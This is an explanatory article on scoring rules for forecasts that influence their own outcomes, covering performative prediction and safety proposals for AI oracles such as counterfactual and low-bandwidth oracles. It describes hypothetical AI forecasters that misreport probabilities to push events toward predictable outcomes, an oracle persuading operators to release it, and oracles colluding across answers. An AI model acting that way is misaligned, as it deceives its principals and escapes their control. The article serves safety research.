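# Safe predictive agents and joint scoring rules: can a forecaster that influences outcomes be made to report honestly?

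## Background: how forecasts are scored, and what changes when a forecast affects the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster using the probabilities it reported and the outcome that then occurred. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to write the formula so that a forecaster who wants the highest expected score does best by reporting exactly what it believes. This result assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome, which is true for weather but often false for stock prices, bank runs and epidemics, because people read the forecast and act on it. The same formula can then reward a forecaster for pushing events towards whatever is easiest to predict. The problem matters to AI safety because one proposal for controlling a very capable AI system is to limit it to making predictions. One suggested remedy, from Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, is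 a joint scoring rule that scores each of several forecasters by how far it beats the others.

### Paying for honest probabilities

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The client must first get the weatherman to state his real probabilities, and this restricts the payment rules the client can use. Later work calls the client the principal, meaning the person or body that asks for forecasts and uses them to choose an action.

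If the principal pays the weatherman the probability he gave to whatever happened, the weatherman can expect to earn more by exaggerating. Suppose he believes that rain has a 70% chance. If he reports 0.7, he expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If he reports that rain is certain, he expects 0.7. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this "linear score" as a rule that has intuitive appeal but rewards overstatement.

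Two classical rules do work. Write p for the list of reported probabilities, with pᵢ the probability given to outcome i. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster receives:

- logarithmic rule: S(p, i) = log pᵢ
- quadratic rule: S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

For the weatherman who believes in a 70% chance of rain, the payments come out as follows (natural logarithms).

| Reported chance of rain | Quadratic payment if it rains | Quadratic payment if dry | Expected quadratic payment | Expected logarithmic payment |
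|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, the honest report has the highest expected score. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the score slightly if it rains but lowers it a lot if it doesn't.

A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. For example, a rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome rated most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. The weatherman gets the same score from saying 0.7, 0.51 or 1.0, so the principal learns only which outcome he thinks more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic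 rule is the cross-entropy loss used in training large language models, with the sign reversed.

### Why near-certain outcomes pay more

Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, that is, one whose graph curves upwards or runs straight. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general form of this result for finitely many outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in the journal version of their paper in 2007. For a yes-or-no event, with p the reported probability of yes, their theorem gives the payments as

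S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p)
S(p, no) = G(p) − p G′(p)

where G is convex and G′ is its slope. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

The theorem is easy to see on a graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1. A forecaster that reports p picks the straight line that touches the curve at p, and if the true probability is q, its expected score is the height of that line at q. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the greatest height available at q is G(q), which the forecaster gets by reporting q. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². A report of 0.9 picks the line with height 0.82 and slope 1.6 at that point, and at 0.7 the line has height 0.82 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.50, the figure in the table. Conversely, for any fixed report, the expected score under any rule is a straight-line function of the true probability.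 Under a proper rule, the honest score at each point is the highest of these lines, so it traces the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex.

An honest forecaster who believes p has an expected score of G(p), which varies with p. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.50 for an honest forecast of 0.5, 0.58 for 0.7 and 0.98 for 0.99. Under the logarithmic rule, it is −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.06 for 0.99. Even if forecasters are equally honest and equally well informed, those forecasting more predictable events have higher expected scores.

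Under a symmetric scoring rule, which treats all outcomes alike as the logarithmic and quadratic rules do, the expected score is higher when the underlying distribution is more extreme. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, attributes this property to all strictly proper rules, which is slightly too broad. Suppose the principal adds a bonus of 3 to the quadratic score whenever the day is dry. The rule stays strictly proper because the bonus does not depend on the report, but an honest 0.5 now has an expected score of 2.00 and an honest 0.99 for rain only 1.01. No such bonus can give an uncertain belief the highest expected score, because a strictly convex curve has its highest point at an end of the interval. In this example, the highest expected score is 4, for certainty that the day will be dry. A bonus of this kind also requires the principal to assign values to outcomes. Hudson prefers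 symmetric rules because they avoid this requirement, since specifying what one values over all outcomes is itself a hard part of AI alignment.

### Two parts of an expected loss

For a yes-or-no event the quadratic score equals 1 minus twice the squared error, where the error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Maximising the score and minimising the squared error therefore come to the same thing, and the squared error is easier to work with. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected squared error is

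q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right, the divergence term, measures how far the report is from the true probability and is zero for an accurate report. The second, the entropy term, measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.21 for the 70% chance of rain, and about 0.01 for an event with probability 0.99. The weatherman who says 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

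The same split exists for every proper rule, provided the scores involved are finite. Gneiting and Raftery define the divergence as the expected score of an honest report minus that of the actual report. The expected score of the actual report is therefore G(q) minus the divergence, and the entropy term is G(q) with its sign reversed. (They call G itself the "entropy function.") For the logarithmic rule, the entropy term is Shannon entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, its standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

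The entropy term is a long-standing problem in meteorology. Some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, so, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, comparing raw scores across different sets of situations mixes up the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the weather. The usual correction is a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper, though Murphy showed in 1973 that for the quadratic rule the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

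The weatherman cannot change the weather, so q(1 − q) is fixed and does not affect his choice of what to report. His report changes only the divergence term, which he reduces to zero by telling the truth.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this as his fourth assumption. Most later work on scoring rules made the same assumption without stating it.

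Forecasts often affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. A forecast of inflation changes what consumers buy, and a forecast of crime changes where the police go. Sometimes this influence is the purpose of the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of predicting that a person will develop a medical condition in order to prevent it. A forecast is called performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts.

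Oesterheld and colleagues describe the influence with a response function f, where f(p) is the probability the forecaster believes the event will have once it has reported p. If other unknown factors also affect the outcome, f averages over them. A forecast is inert when f is constant. The forecaster knows f and the principal does not, so the principal cannot simply work out the true probability from a distorted report.

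A report p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning the forecast is still accurate after people have read it and acted. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty, under which the forecaster reports what it believes will happen given that it makes that report. A forecast of what would have happened had it kept silent may be badly wrong about what does happen. The standard also matters in practice, because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from p if f(p) can be far from it.

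Their illustration is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A published forecast of 0.3 reassures people more than it alarms them, and the probability of a run comes out at about 0.25. A forecast of 0.7 produces about 0.72. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one had produced, its forecasts would settle towards 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and towards 0.9 from any start above it. Only a forecast of exactly 0.6 would stay in the middle.

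All three fixed points are honest, and the newspaper's choice among them goes a long way towards deciding whether the bank survives. Now apply the quadratic rule. With a performative forecast the expected squared error becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

and the report affects both terms. At a fixed point the divergence term is zero, which leaves an entropy term of 0.09 at 0.1, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9. The AI does better at either extreme than in the middle, and it has no reason at all to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives to the one under which it probably fails. Nor will the AI necessarily settle on a fixed point, since, as Oesterheld and colleagues prove, the best-scoring report is usually not one.

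Fixed points do not always exist. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every forecast is wrong. This happens because the response jumps suddenly at one half. If f is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. There is exactly one if, in addition, any change in the forecast changes f by at most some fixed fraction (below one) of that amount. If the policymakers instead responded gradually, so that a forecast of p made the chance of an outbreak 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. However, it is also the least informative forecast and has the largest entropy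 term.

Honesty in this sense is therefore a limited goal, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. Ideally, they say, a powerful forecaster would not reason about how to influence the world at all, and failing that, it would choose good fixed points over bad ones. They defend the narrower standard because a principal who could rely on the forecaster to report fixed points could at least ask it only questions that have a single, acceptable fixed point.

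### Oracle AI and performative prediction

Two groups of researchers came to the problem from different directions. One was looking for safe ways to use AI systems more capable than people, such as oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle, able to affect the world only through its answers, might use them to persuade its operators to give it more control if it were sufficiently able. Hudson credits this work with starting the concern about predictions that affect outcomes in the case of oracles. Strictly proper scoring rules seem the natural way to reward an oracle for accuracy, so McCarthy's assumption came to matter for AI safety.

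The other group worked on ordinary machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced that term for predictions that are used to make decisions and so influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions had long been a basic concern in economics, finance and the social sciences, but machine learning had developed by treating pattern recognition as a static problem. Engineers saw the effect as an unexplained change in the data after a model went into use, and dealt with it by retraining the model.

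Perdomo and colleagues distinguished performatively optimal models from performatively stable ones. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own influence on the data is counted. A performatively stable model cannot be refuted "on the basis of the data that it induces", as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are the fixed points, and the optimal report is the one a score-maximising forecaster would choose. Machine-learning researchers mostly take the loss as given and study how to make it small. Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask which scoring rules, if any, a principal could use to make the optimal report honest.

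## Why a single forecaster's best-scoring report is inaccurate

A forecaster that can influence the outcome trades off accuracy against the predictability of the outcome, because its report affects both the divergence term and the entropy term. Oesterheld and colleagues work out which report p has the highest expected score, S(p, f(p)), and how far that report can be from the truth.

### A worked case

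Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people give a little more readily when the forecast is high. A simple response function for this is a straight line:

f(p) = p* + a(p − p*)

Here p* is the fixed point, and the slope a is the share of any change in the forecast that carries over into the true probability. In this example, p* is 0.8 and a is 0.2, so a forecast of 0.8 is accurate and a forecast of 0.9 raises the true probability to 0.82. The table uses the quadratic rule, which gives a score of 1 minus twice the squared error.

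| Report | True probability | Divergence term | Entropy term | Expected squared error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0064 | 0.1716 | 0.1780 | 0.644 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.680 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0016 | 0.1539 | 0.1555 | 0.689 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 | 0.692 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.0144 | 0.1411 | 0.1555 | 0.689 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.1600 | 0.680 |

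The forecaster scores best by reporting 0.9, which is 0.08 too high. The exaggeration raises the divergence penalty by 0.0064 but lowers the entropy penalty by 0.0124. Above 0.9, divergence rises faster than entropy falls, but even a report that success is certain scores as well as the honest one.

The same calculation works for any p* and a. Putting f(p) into the expected squared error gives

(1 − a)p* + (a − 2(1 − a)p*)p + (1 − 2a)p²

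If a is below ½, this curve has a single lowest point, at

p = ((1 − a)p* − a/2) / (1 − 2a)

The best report equals the fixed point p* plus a(p* − ½)/(1 − 2a). When a is between 0 and ½, the forecaster exaggerates away from ½, and it exaggerates more when p* is farther from ½ or the forecaster's influence is larger. If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the forecaster reports 1 or 0. With a = 0.2, this happens for every fixed point above 0.875 or below 0.125. Once a reaches ½, the curve's lowest point is at 0 or 1, so the forecaster reports the likelier outcome as certain unless p* is exactly ½. If p* and a are both 0.6, it reports 1 and the true probability becomes 0.84.

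The formula also applies when people react against the forecast, in which case *a* is negative. With p* = 0.8 and *a* = −0.2, the best report is about 0.76. By reporting less confidence than it has, the forecaster raises the true probability to about 0.81.

In the bank-run example, the best honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, tied with an expected squared error of 0.09. If the newspaper's AI instead reports that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected squared error falls to 0.054. Among forecasts that leave the bank likely to survive, the lowest expected squared error is about 0.078, which the AI gets by reporting 0.03, which makes the probability of a run 0.08. The AI therefore scores best under the quadratic rule by reporting that a run is certain.

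### Why every strictly proper rule has this problem

Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 0.8 scores 0.92 if the campaign succeeds and −0.28 if it fails. This difference of 1.2 gives the forecaster an incentive to make success more likely. If it raises its report by 0.01, the chance of success rises by 0.002, which adds 0.0024 to its expected score. The resulting inaccuracy lowers that score by only about 0.0001, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, so the forecaster gains by slightly overstating the chance of success.

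*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022), a post that preceded the paper, compares the forecaster to a trader who buys securities that pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election. A trader who can't influence the election buys at every price up to the probability he assigns to a win. A trader whose purchases make the candidate more likely to win will buy a few more at a loss, because the extra purchases raise the value of the securities he already holds.

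Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster's stake in the outcome is the difference between its scores for the two outcomes, S(p, yes) − S(p, no), where p is the probability it reports. This difference equals G′(p), the slope of the convex function G that generates the rule. If the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so its slope is zero for at most one value of p. A forecaster that reports any other probability prefers one outcome to the other.

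Making G flat, which a reader of the post asked about, would remove the temptation, because an honest forecaster would expect the same score whatever it believed. But the forecaster would also get that score whatever it reported, so it would have no reason to be honest. The curve in G that rewards honesty about fixed events also gives the forecaster a stake in events it can influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues generalise this in two results. The first is that for every strictly proper rule and every forecast p* other than complete certainty, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p* but under which another report scores higher. Their proof starts from a world in which every forecast fulfils itself, so f(p) = p. Because G is strictly convex, some forecast p′ scores higher than p* in this world. They then move the true probability a small fraction of the way back towards p*,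 whatever the forecast, which leaves p* as the only fixed point. If the fraction is small enough, the expected score of p′ falls only slightly and still exceeds that of p*. For example, under the quadratic rule with p* = 0.5 and a fraction of 15%, a report of 0.9 produces a true probability of 0.84 and scores 0.724, against 0.5 for the honest report.

A principal therefore can't make an oracle safe merely by asking it only questions that have a single, acceptable fixed point.

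For the second result, Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that gives no special weight to any particular value or slope. The best report is then almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0 or 1. At any other best report, the slope of the expected score must be zero. If that report is also a fixed point, this requires f′(p) × G′(p) = 0, which means that either the forecast has no influence at that point or the forecaster has no stake there. The probability that f has a fixed point meeting either condition is zero. Forecasts with no influence, such as weather forecasts, are an exception, but this kind of distribution almost never produces them. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the error, which could be as small as one in a million.

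### How large the error can be

Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p) = 0

The first part is the effect on accuracy of raising the report slightly, and the second is the value to the forecaster of the resulting change in the outcome. Rearranged, this becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The error is the sensitivity of f times the slope of G divided by the curvature of G. The slope measures the forecaster's stake in the outcome, and the curvature measures how quickly the expected score falls as the report becomes less accurate. If the best report is 0 or 1, the error is at most the absolute value of this quantity.

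For the quadratic rule, the ratio of slope to curvature is p − ½. The error in the crowdfunding case is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, as in the table. In general, the error can't exceed L/2, where L is the greatest sensitivity of f. The logarithmic rule does better because its ratio, p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), never exceeds about 0.22. In the crowdfunding case, the best report under this rule is about 0.855, and the true probability is then 0.811.

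Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster also never gains by claiming certainty about an uncertain outcome, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. The forecaster's errors can still matter when one outcome is rare. If the fixed point is 0.99 and a is 0.2, the forecaster reports a 0.4% chance of failure when the true chance is about 0.9%. The gap is only half a percentage point, but a principal who relied on the report to insure against failure would set aside less than half of what was needed.

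With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same bound using straight-line distances between probability distributions and the smallest curvature of G in any direction. (Measured this way, the crowdfunding error is 0.113 rather than 0.08, because the probabilities of success and failure are both off by 0.08.)

If L is below 1, the distance between the best report and the fixed point, D, also has a bound. The true distribution is at most L × D from the fixed point, so the report and the true distribution are at least (1 − L) × D apart. Dividing the bound on the report's error by 1 − L therefore gives a bound on D. This second bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and no strictly proper scoring rule can give a better one.

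In their example, the response function gives a true probability of 0.024 for a forecast of 0, rises with slope 0.97 to 0.8 for a forecast of 0.8, and is flat above that. The only honest forecast is 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best by reporting 0, which lowers the true probability to 0.024 and scores 0.952, compared with 0.680 for reporting 0.8. A principal who checked such forecasts against events would find them almost perfectly accurate, even though the forecaster had made a likely event very unlikely.

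All these bounds assume that f has no sudden jumps. Boeken and colleagues consider cases in which any nearly correct forecast makes the outcome hard to predict, while a wrong forecast makes it easy to predict. The forecaster then scores better by being wrong. They use such cases to prove that no classical scoring rule is proper in every performative setting, except trivial rules that always give the same score.

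### Exponential rules

The principal usually can't control how people respond to a forecast, but it can reduce the error by choosing a G with a small ratio of slope to curvature. If the slope is exponential, G′(p) = e^(Kp), then the curvature is K times the slope at every point, so the ratio is 1/K and the error can't exceed L/K. For any limit L on the sensitivity of f, the principal can therefore make a two-outcome forecast as accurate as it likes by choosing a large enough K.

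In the crowdfunding case, a principal who wants errors of at most 0.01 needs K = 0.2/0.01 = 20. The forecaster then reports 0.8125 and the true probability is 0.8025.

This rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. The penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 20 the same mistake is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. A human forecaster would have to risk losing millions of dollars in one part of the probability scale and a few cents in another. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict much less well where the penalties are small. The earlier post also mentions numerical problems in training.

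A different formula can't avoid this. To keep the error small for every response function up to a given sensitivity, the slope of G has to grow at a rate proportional to its own size, which means it grows exponentially. For example, if the sensitivity can be as high as 1 and the error must stay below 0.01, the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the slope must increase by at least 50% for every 0.02 increase in probability, over most of the range where it is positive. Over a quarter of the probability scale, that multiplies it more than a hundredfold. By the same argument, where the slope is negative, its magnitude must grow at this rate as the probability decreases.

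Exponential rules also make the forecaster prefer some honest forecasts to others. Since e^(Kp) is always positive, the forecaster gains whenever the event becomes more likely. If there are several fixed points, it will aim for roughly the highest. In the bank-run case, it will aim for a 0.9 probability of a run if p is the probability of a run, but a 0.1 probability of a run if the principal defines p as the probability that the bank survives. The principal can therefore choose which outcome the forecaster favors, but only if it already knows which outcome it wants.

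### Three or more outcomes

With two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport only by moving probability from one to the other, and an exponential rule penalizes this heavily. A third outcome gives it another way to misreport.

Suppose outcome A has a probability of 0.8, and B and C have 0.1 each. Suppose also that people react to the forecast, so that for every 0.1 by which the reported probability of B exceeds that of C, the probability of A rises by 0.01, with B and C losing equal amounts. The only honest forecast is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which scores 0.660 on average under the quadratic rule. A forecaster that reports 0.814 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.023 for C scores 0.670. Its figure for A is correct, but B and C each have a true probability of 0.093. Misreporting B and C improves the forecaster's score because it makes A more certain.

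To prevent this, the principal would have to penalize errors between B and C as heavily as the forecaster's stake in A requires, but geometry limits how heavily it can do so. The possible forecasts can be drawn as points in a triangle, with G as a bowl above it and contour lines connecting the points where G has the same height. The forecaster gains when the true distribution moves uphill. If it misreports along a contour, the penalty depends on the curvature of G in that direction, which equals the slope times how sharply the contour bends. A steeper bowl increases the gain and the penalty together, so only sharper bends would help, and the contours can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show this by drawing a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and taking the contour through the highest point of G on the circle. Because that contour encloses the circle,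 it must have a fairly straight stretch. They then construct a response function that rewards a forecaster for misreporting along that stretch.

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given sensitivity L. When L is small, the lowest error that any rule can guarantee is at least √6/192 (about 0.013) times L. The quadratic rule guarantees an error of at most about 0.82L for three outcomes. The gap between these bounds is wide, so better rules might exist.

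### Simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues computed how inaccurate the best report is in simple cases under the quadratic rule. For two outcomes, they used the straight-line response described above, with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points across the whole range. For slopes up to ½, the largest error they found equals the theoretical bound of a/2. The error is largest when the formula for the best report first reaches 0 or 1. In the crowdfunding case with a = 0.2, this happens at a fixed point of 0.875, where the best report is 1 and the true probability is 0.9.

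When a is above ½, the largest error is (1 − a)/2. It falls again as a increases because the forecaster can't report more than 1 and the response function moves the true probability closer to whatever is forecast. At a = 0.9, a forecaster with a fixed point just above ½ reports 1 and is wrong by only 0.05, but its report has moved the true probability from about 0.5 to 0.95.

For five outcomes, they gave each one a randomly chosen distribution, representing what would happen if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A less confident forecast produces a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 such worlds and stopped 52 runs that took longer than 120 seconds, leaving 948. The results below are straight-line distances.

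| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best report | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Overstating one outcome's probability and understating another's by 7 percentage points each gives an error of 0.100. The error and the shift in the outcome were strongly correlated (0.958), so a large shift usually came with a visible error, unlike in some of the two-outcome cases above.

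With five outcomes, the bound based on sensitivity alone exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average. It was this loose because it allows for a forecaster that reports certainty and a world that responds most strongly in exactly the direction that helps the forecaster, and the two rarely occur together in random worlds. A second version, which also uses how far the report is from giving all outcomes equal probability, exceeded the error by only 0.064. But a principal can calculate it only after receiving the report, so it can't help the principal decide beforehand whether to trust the forecaster.

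The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from the uniform distribution (0.411) than with sensitivity, the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). This fits the error formula, since a forecaster's score depends more on which outcome occurs when one outcome is much more likely than the others.

These averages come from randomly generated worlds in which the forecaster is often very influential, so they don't estimate how inaccurate a real forecaster would be. That depends on how strongly people respond to real forecasts. Linear responses also leave out much of what makes performative forecasts dangerous. Except in degenerate cases, they have exactly one fixed point, so they can't represent a forecaster choosing between a bank's survival and its collapse. Their sensitivity is the same everywhere, whereas a government or a crowd of depositors may ignore a forecast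 until it crosses some threshold. The two-outcome simulations also excluded negative slopes, so they included no self-defeating forecasts.

Each simulated forecaster also makes only one forecast. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that a single yes-or-no forecast may give an AI system little power over the world, but that its influence could be larger across many forecasts, or in one forecast with many possible outcomes.

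Finally, the simulated forecaster knows f exactly and searches for the report with the highest score. A trained AI system might do neither. Some training methods lead to fixed points rather than the highest-scoring report, because they adjust the forecast while treating the distribution of outcomes as given.

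## Ways to remove the influence of a single forecast

The forecaster in the crowdfunding case reports 0.9 instead of 0.8 because its score depends on an outcome that its report influences. With three or more outcomes, no scoring formula can make this error arbitrarily small. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the forecaster's influence from affecting its reward.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

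Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring a forecast only when nobody has seen it. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers one question per episode. After it computes an answer, a random device hides that answer with some small probability, an event they call an erasure. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and switch it off before reading the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

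The oracle gets zero reward whenever its answer could influence anyone, so only the cases where the answer is erased affect its choice. In those cases nobody reads the answer, so it can't change the probability of the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is therefore the probability of the event given an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Even this oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because the operators have already ended its episode by the time they read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The first copy has no effect on the oracle's reward.

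The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, these profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, it forecast 6 and the company earned 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

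Sometimes the principal wants a counterfactual forecast. In the epidemic example, where any forecast above one half leads to social distancing, every published forecast is wrong. A counterfactual oracle would report that an outbreak is certain if nobody reads the forecast, and policymakers would then prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them.

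The design also has practical drawbacks. If erasures happen in 1% of episodes, the operators must ask about a hundred questions to get one scored answer, and they can't read that answer. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. This avoids losing real answers, but the result depends on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads its answer.

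Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the incentive to influence outcomes in place but limits which answers the oracle can give. The oracle must choose from a list of answers that the operators consider safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. If the question is which share will do best next week, the oracle may still choose one that its own recommendation would push up. The design therefore works best when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. It also requires each oracle to optimize only the score for its current answer. If two oracles each supplied half of a longer answer and were scored together, they could combine harmless halves into a dangerous message.

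### Paying for accuracy alone

A principal can safely score a published forecast if the payment depends on its accuracy and not on how predictable the outcome was. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tries to achieve this with audits. In his model, a yes-or-no event has probability p* before the forecaster reports p. Under drift, the probability then moves towards the forecast, to αp + (1 − α)p*, the same linear response as in the crowdfunding case. Under reversion, a confident forecast moves the probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. An auditor may later discover a misreport and fine the forecaster. The expected fine is c × D(p, p*), where c scales the fine and D is a divergence that is zero for an honest report and grows with the error.

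Adding fines to an ordinary score isn't enough. Chan proves that, under strictly proper rules that treat yes and no alike, reporting p* is never the best choice when p* lies strictly between 0 and 1 and isn't ½. This holds however large the fine is. For small errors, the expected fine grows only with the square of the error, as does the score's own penalty for inaccuracy, so the forecaster still gains more than it loses from a slight misreport.

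A large fine can still make the misreport small. Suppose the forecaster's score is minus the squared error and the auditor catches a misreport with probability (p − p*)². Under drift, as long as c is above 2α − 1, the best report is

p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4α)

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the scale. In the crowdfunding case, with p* = 0.8 and α = 0.2, no fine gives the familiar report of 0.9. Bringing the report down to 0.81 takes a fine of 5.4, more than five times the gap between the best and worst possible scores.

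Chan proposes a constant score. The forecaster receives a fixed salary k and can lose money only through audits, so its expected pay is k − c × D(p, p*), which is highest when it reports p*. It gains nothing by influencing the outcome. But the auditor needs evidence about p*, which the principal hired the forecaster to estimate, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. He also doubts that audit costs can be imposed on algorithms.

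The salary and audit reward forecasting the probability as it stood before publication, but publishing the forecast can change that probability. Under reversion with p* = 0.8, publishing a report of 0.8 lowers the true probability to about 0.69. A report of about 0.73 would remain accurate after publication.

Boeken and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating the divergence from what happens after publication. Suppose the principal publishes the same forecast p for n independent events that all respond to it in the same way, and a share ȳ of them occur. For the quadratic score, their estimate of the divergence is

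(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The first part alone overestimates (p − q)² on average, because ȳ varies by chance around the true probability q. The average excess is q(1 − q)/n, which is also the average of the second part. Subtracting the second part therefore gives an unbiased estimate of (p − q)². The principal pays the forecaster the negative of this estimate, so the forecaster's expected pay has no entropy term.

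Suppose two identical crowdfunding campaigns share one forecast. A report of 0.9 gives each a 0.82 chance of success, while a report of 0.8 gives each a 0.8 chance.

| Campaigns that succeed | Probability after a report of 0.9 | Estimated divergence | Probability after a report of 0.8 | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6724 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.2952 | −0.09 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
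| Neither | 0.0324 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.0064 | | 0 |

The forecaster now loses 0.0064 on average by exaggerating, whereas the ordinary score would have rewarded the exaggeration. The average estimate can't be negative, although a single estimate can be.

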